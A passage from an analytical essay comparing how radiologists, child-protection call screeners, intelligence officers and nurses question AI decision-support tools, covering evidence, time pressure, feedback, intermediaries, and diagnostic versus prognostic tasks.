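Probing is most consistently associated with having independent evidence. Chest radiologists, child protection staff and intelligence officers all had something to check the AI's result against, and all used it. Breast radiologists also had plenty of evidence but seldom used it to question the AI's marks, so evidence makes probing possible but does not ensure it. The children's radiologists, who had one X-ray and an atlas, looked again but learned nothing from it.

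Time pressure also fits the pattern fairly well. The breast radiologists had the least time, and hurry led them to dismiss the tool's marks, whereas one call screener usually followed the score more when in a hurry. The effort of disagreeing may explain the difference, since ignoring a mark on a mammogram takes a second, while overriding a mandatory score requires an approval and a written reason. It may also matter that most of the breast tool's marks were wrong.

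Feedback on outcomes cannot explain the differences, because hardly anyone in these settings gets enough of it. An employer sees how the people it hires perform but never learns how the candidates it rejected would have done. A county that does not investigate a family learns more only if somebody calls about that family again. Feedback from users to developers seems to have mattered more. Allegheny's staff criticized their tool less once they concluded that nobody would act on their comments, and the intelligence officers gave up on their tool after the data scientists dismissed their findings.

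When one group interprets an AI tool's output for another, the interpreters do most of the questioning. The Dutch intelligence officers examined the predictions much more closely than managers would have, and the managers then checked nothing themselves. At Duke, the nurses who relayed sepsis alerts also read the charts first, but they called a doctor who could examine the patient and disagree. Interpreters are a safeguard only if the next person still checks. The Dutch managers had no way to notice that the advice no longer came from the system they had praised.

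### Where the comparison fails

A radiologist uses an AI tool to help determine something that is already true, such as whether a spot is cancer, while the tools in Allegheny County and the Netherlands predict future events. De-Arteaga and colleagues call the first kind of task diagnostic and the second prognostic. They note that researchers have mostly found excessive trust in AI on diagnostic tasks and excessive distrust on prognostic tasks, where even good predictions are often wrong. Sepsis alerts fall somewhere between the two.

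A decision based on a prediction can also change the outcome. If police patrol a street and no burglary follows, the patrol may have prevented it or the prediction may have been wrong. One call screener pointed out that the risk of removal from the home is bound to rise when the county gets involved, because only the county can remove a child. Call screeners have no equivalent of the biopsy that can show a radiologist that a mark was false, so they check whether a score's inputs are right and relevant.

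A hotline worker may believe the score and still go against it. The tool estimates what will happen over about two years, while staff mostly ask whether a child is safe now. Some staff accepted the longer view as a useful addition, and others thought it had no place in the decision. A radiologist and a screening tool look for the same disease, so an override usually means that the radiologist thinks the tool is wrong. An override on the hotline may mean only that a future risk does not justify an investigation today.

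Five rows are also too few to separate four overlapping features, and the sites were not a random sample. Kawakami and colleagues note that public agencies rarely let researchers watch their staff at work. Those that do may also give their staff more room than most to disagree with a computer.
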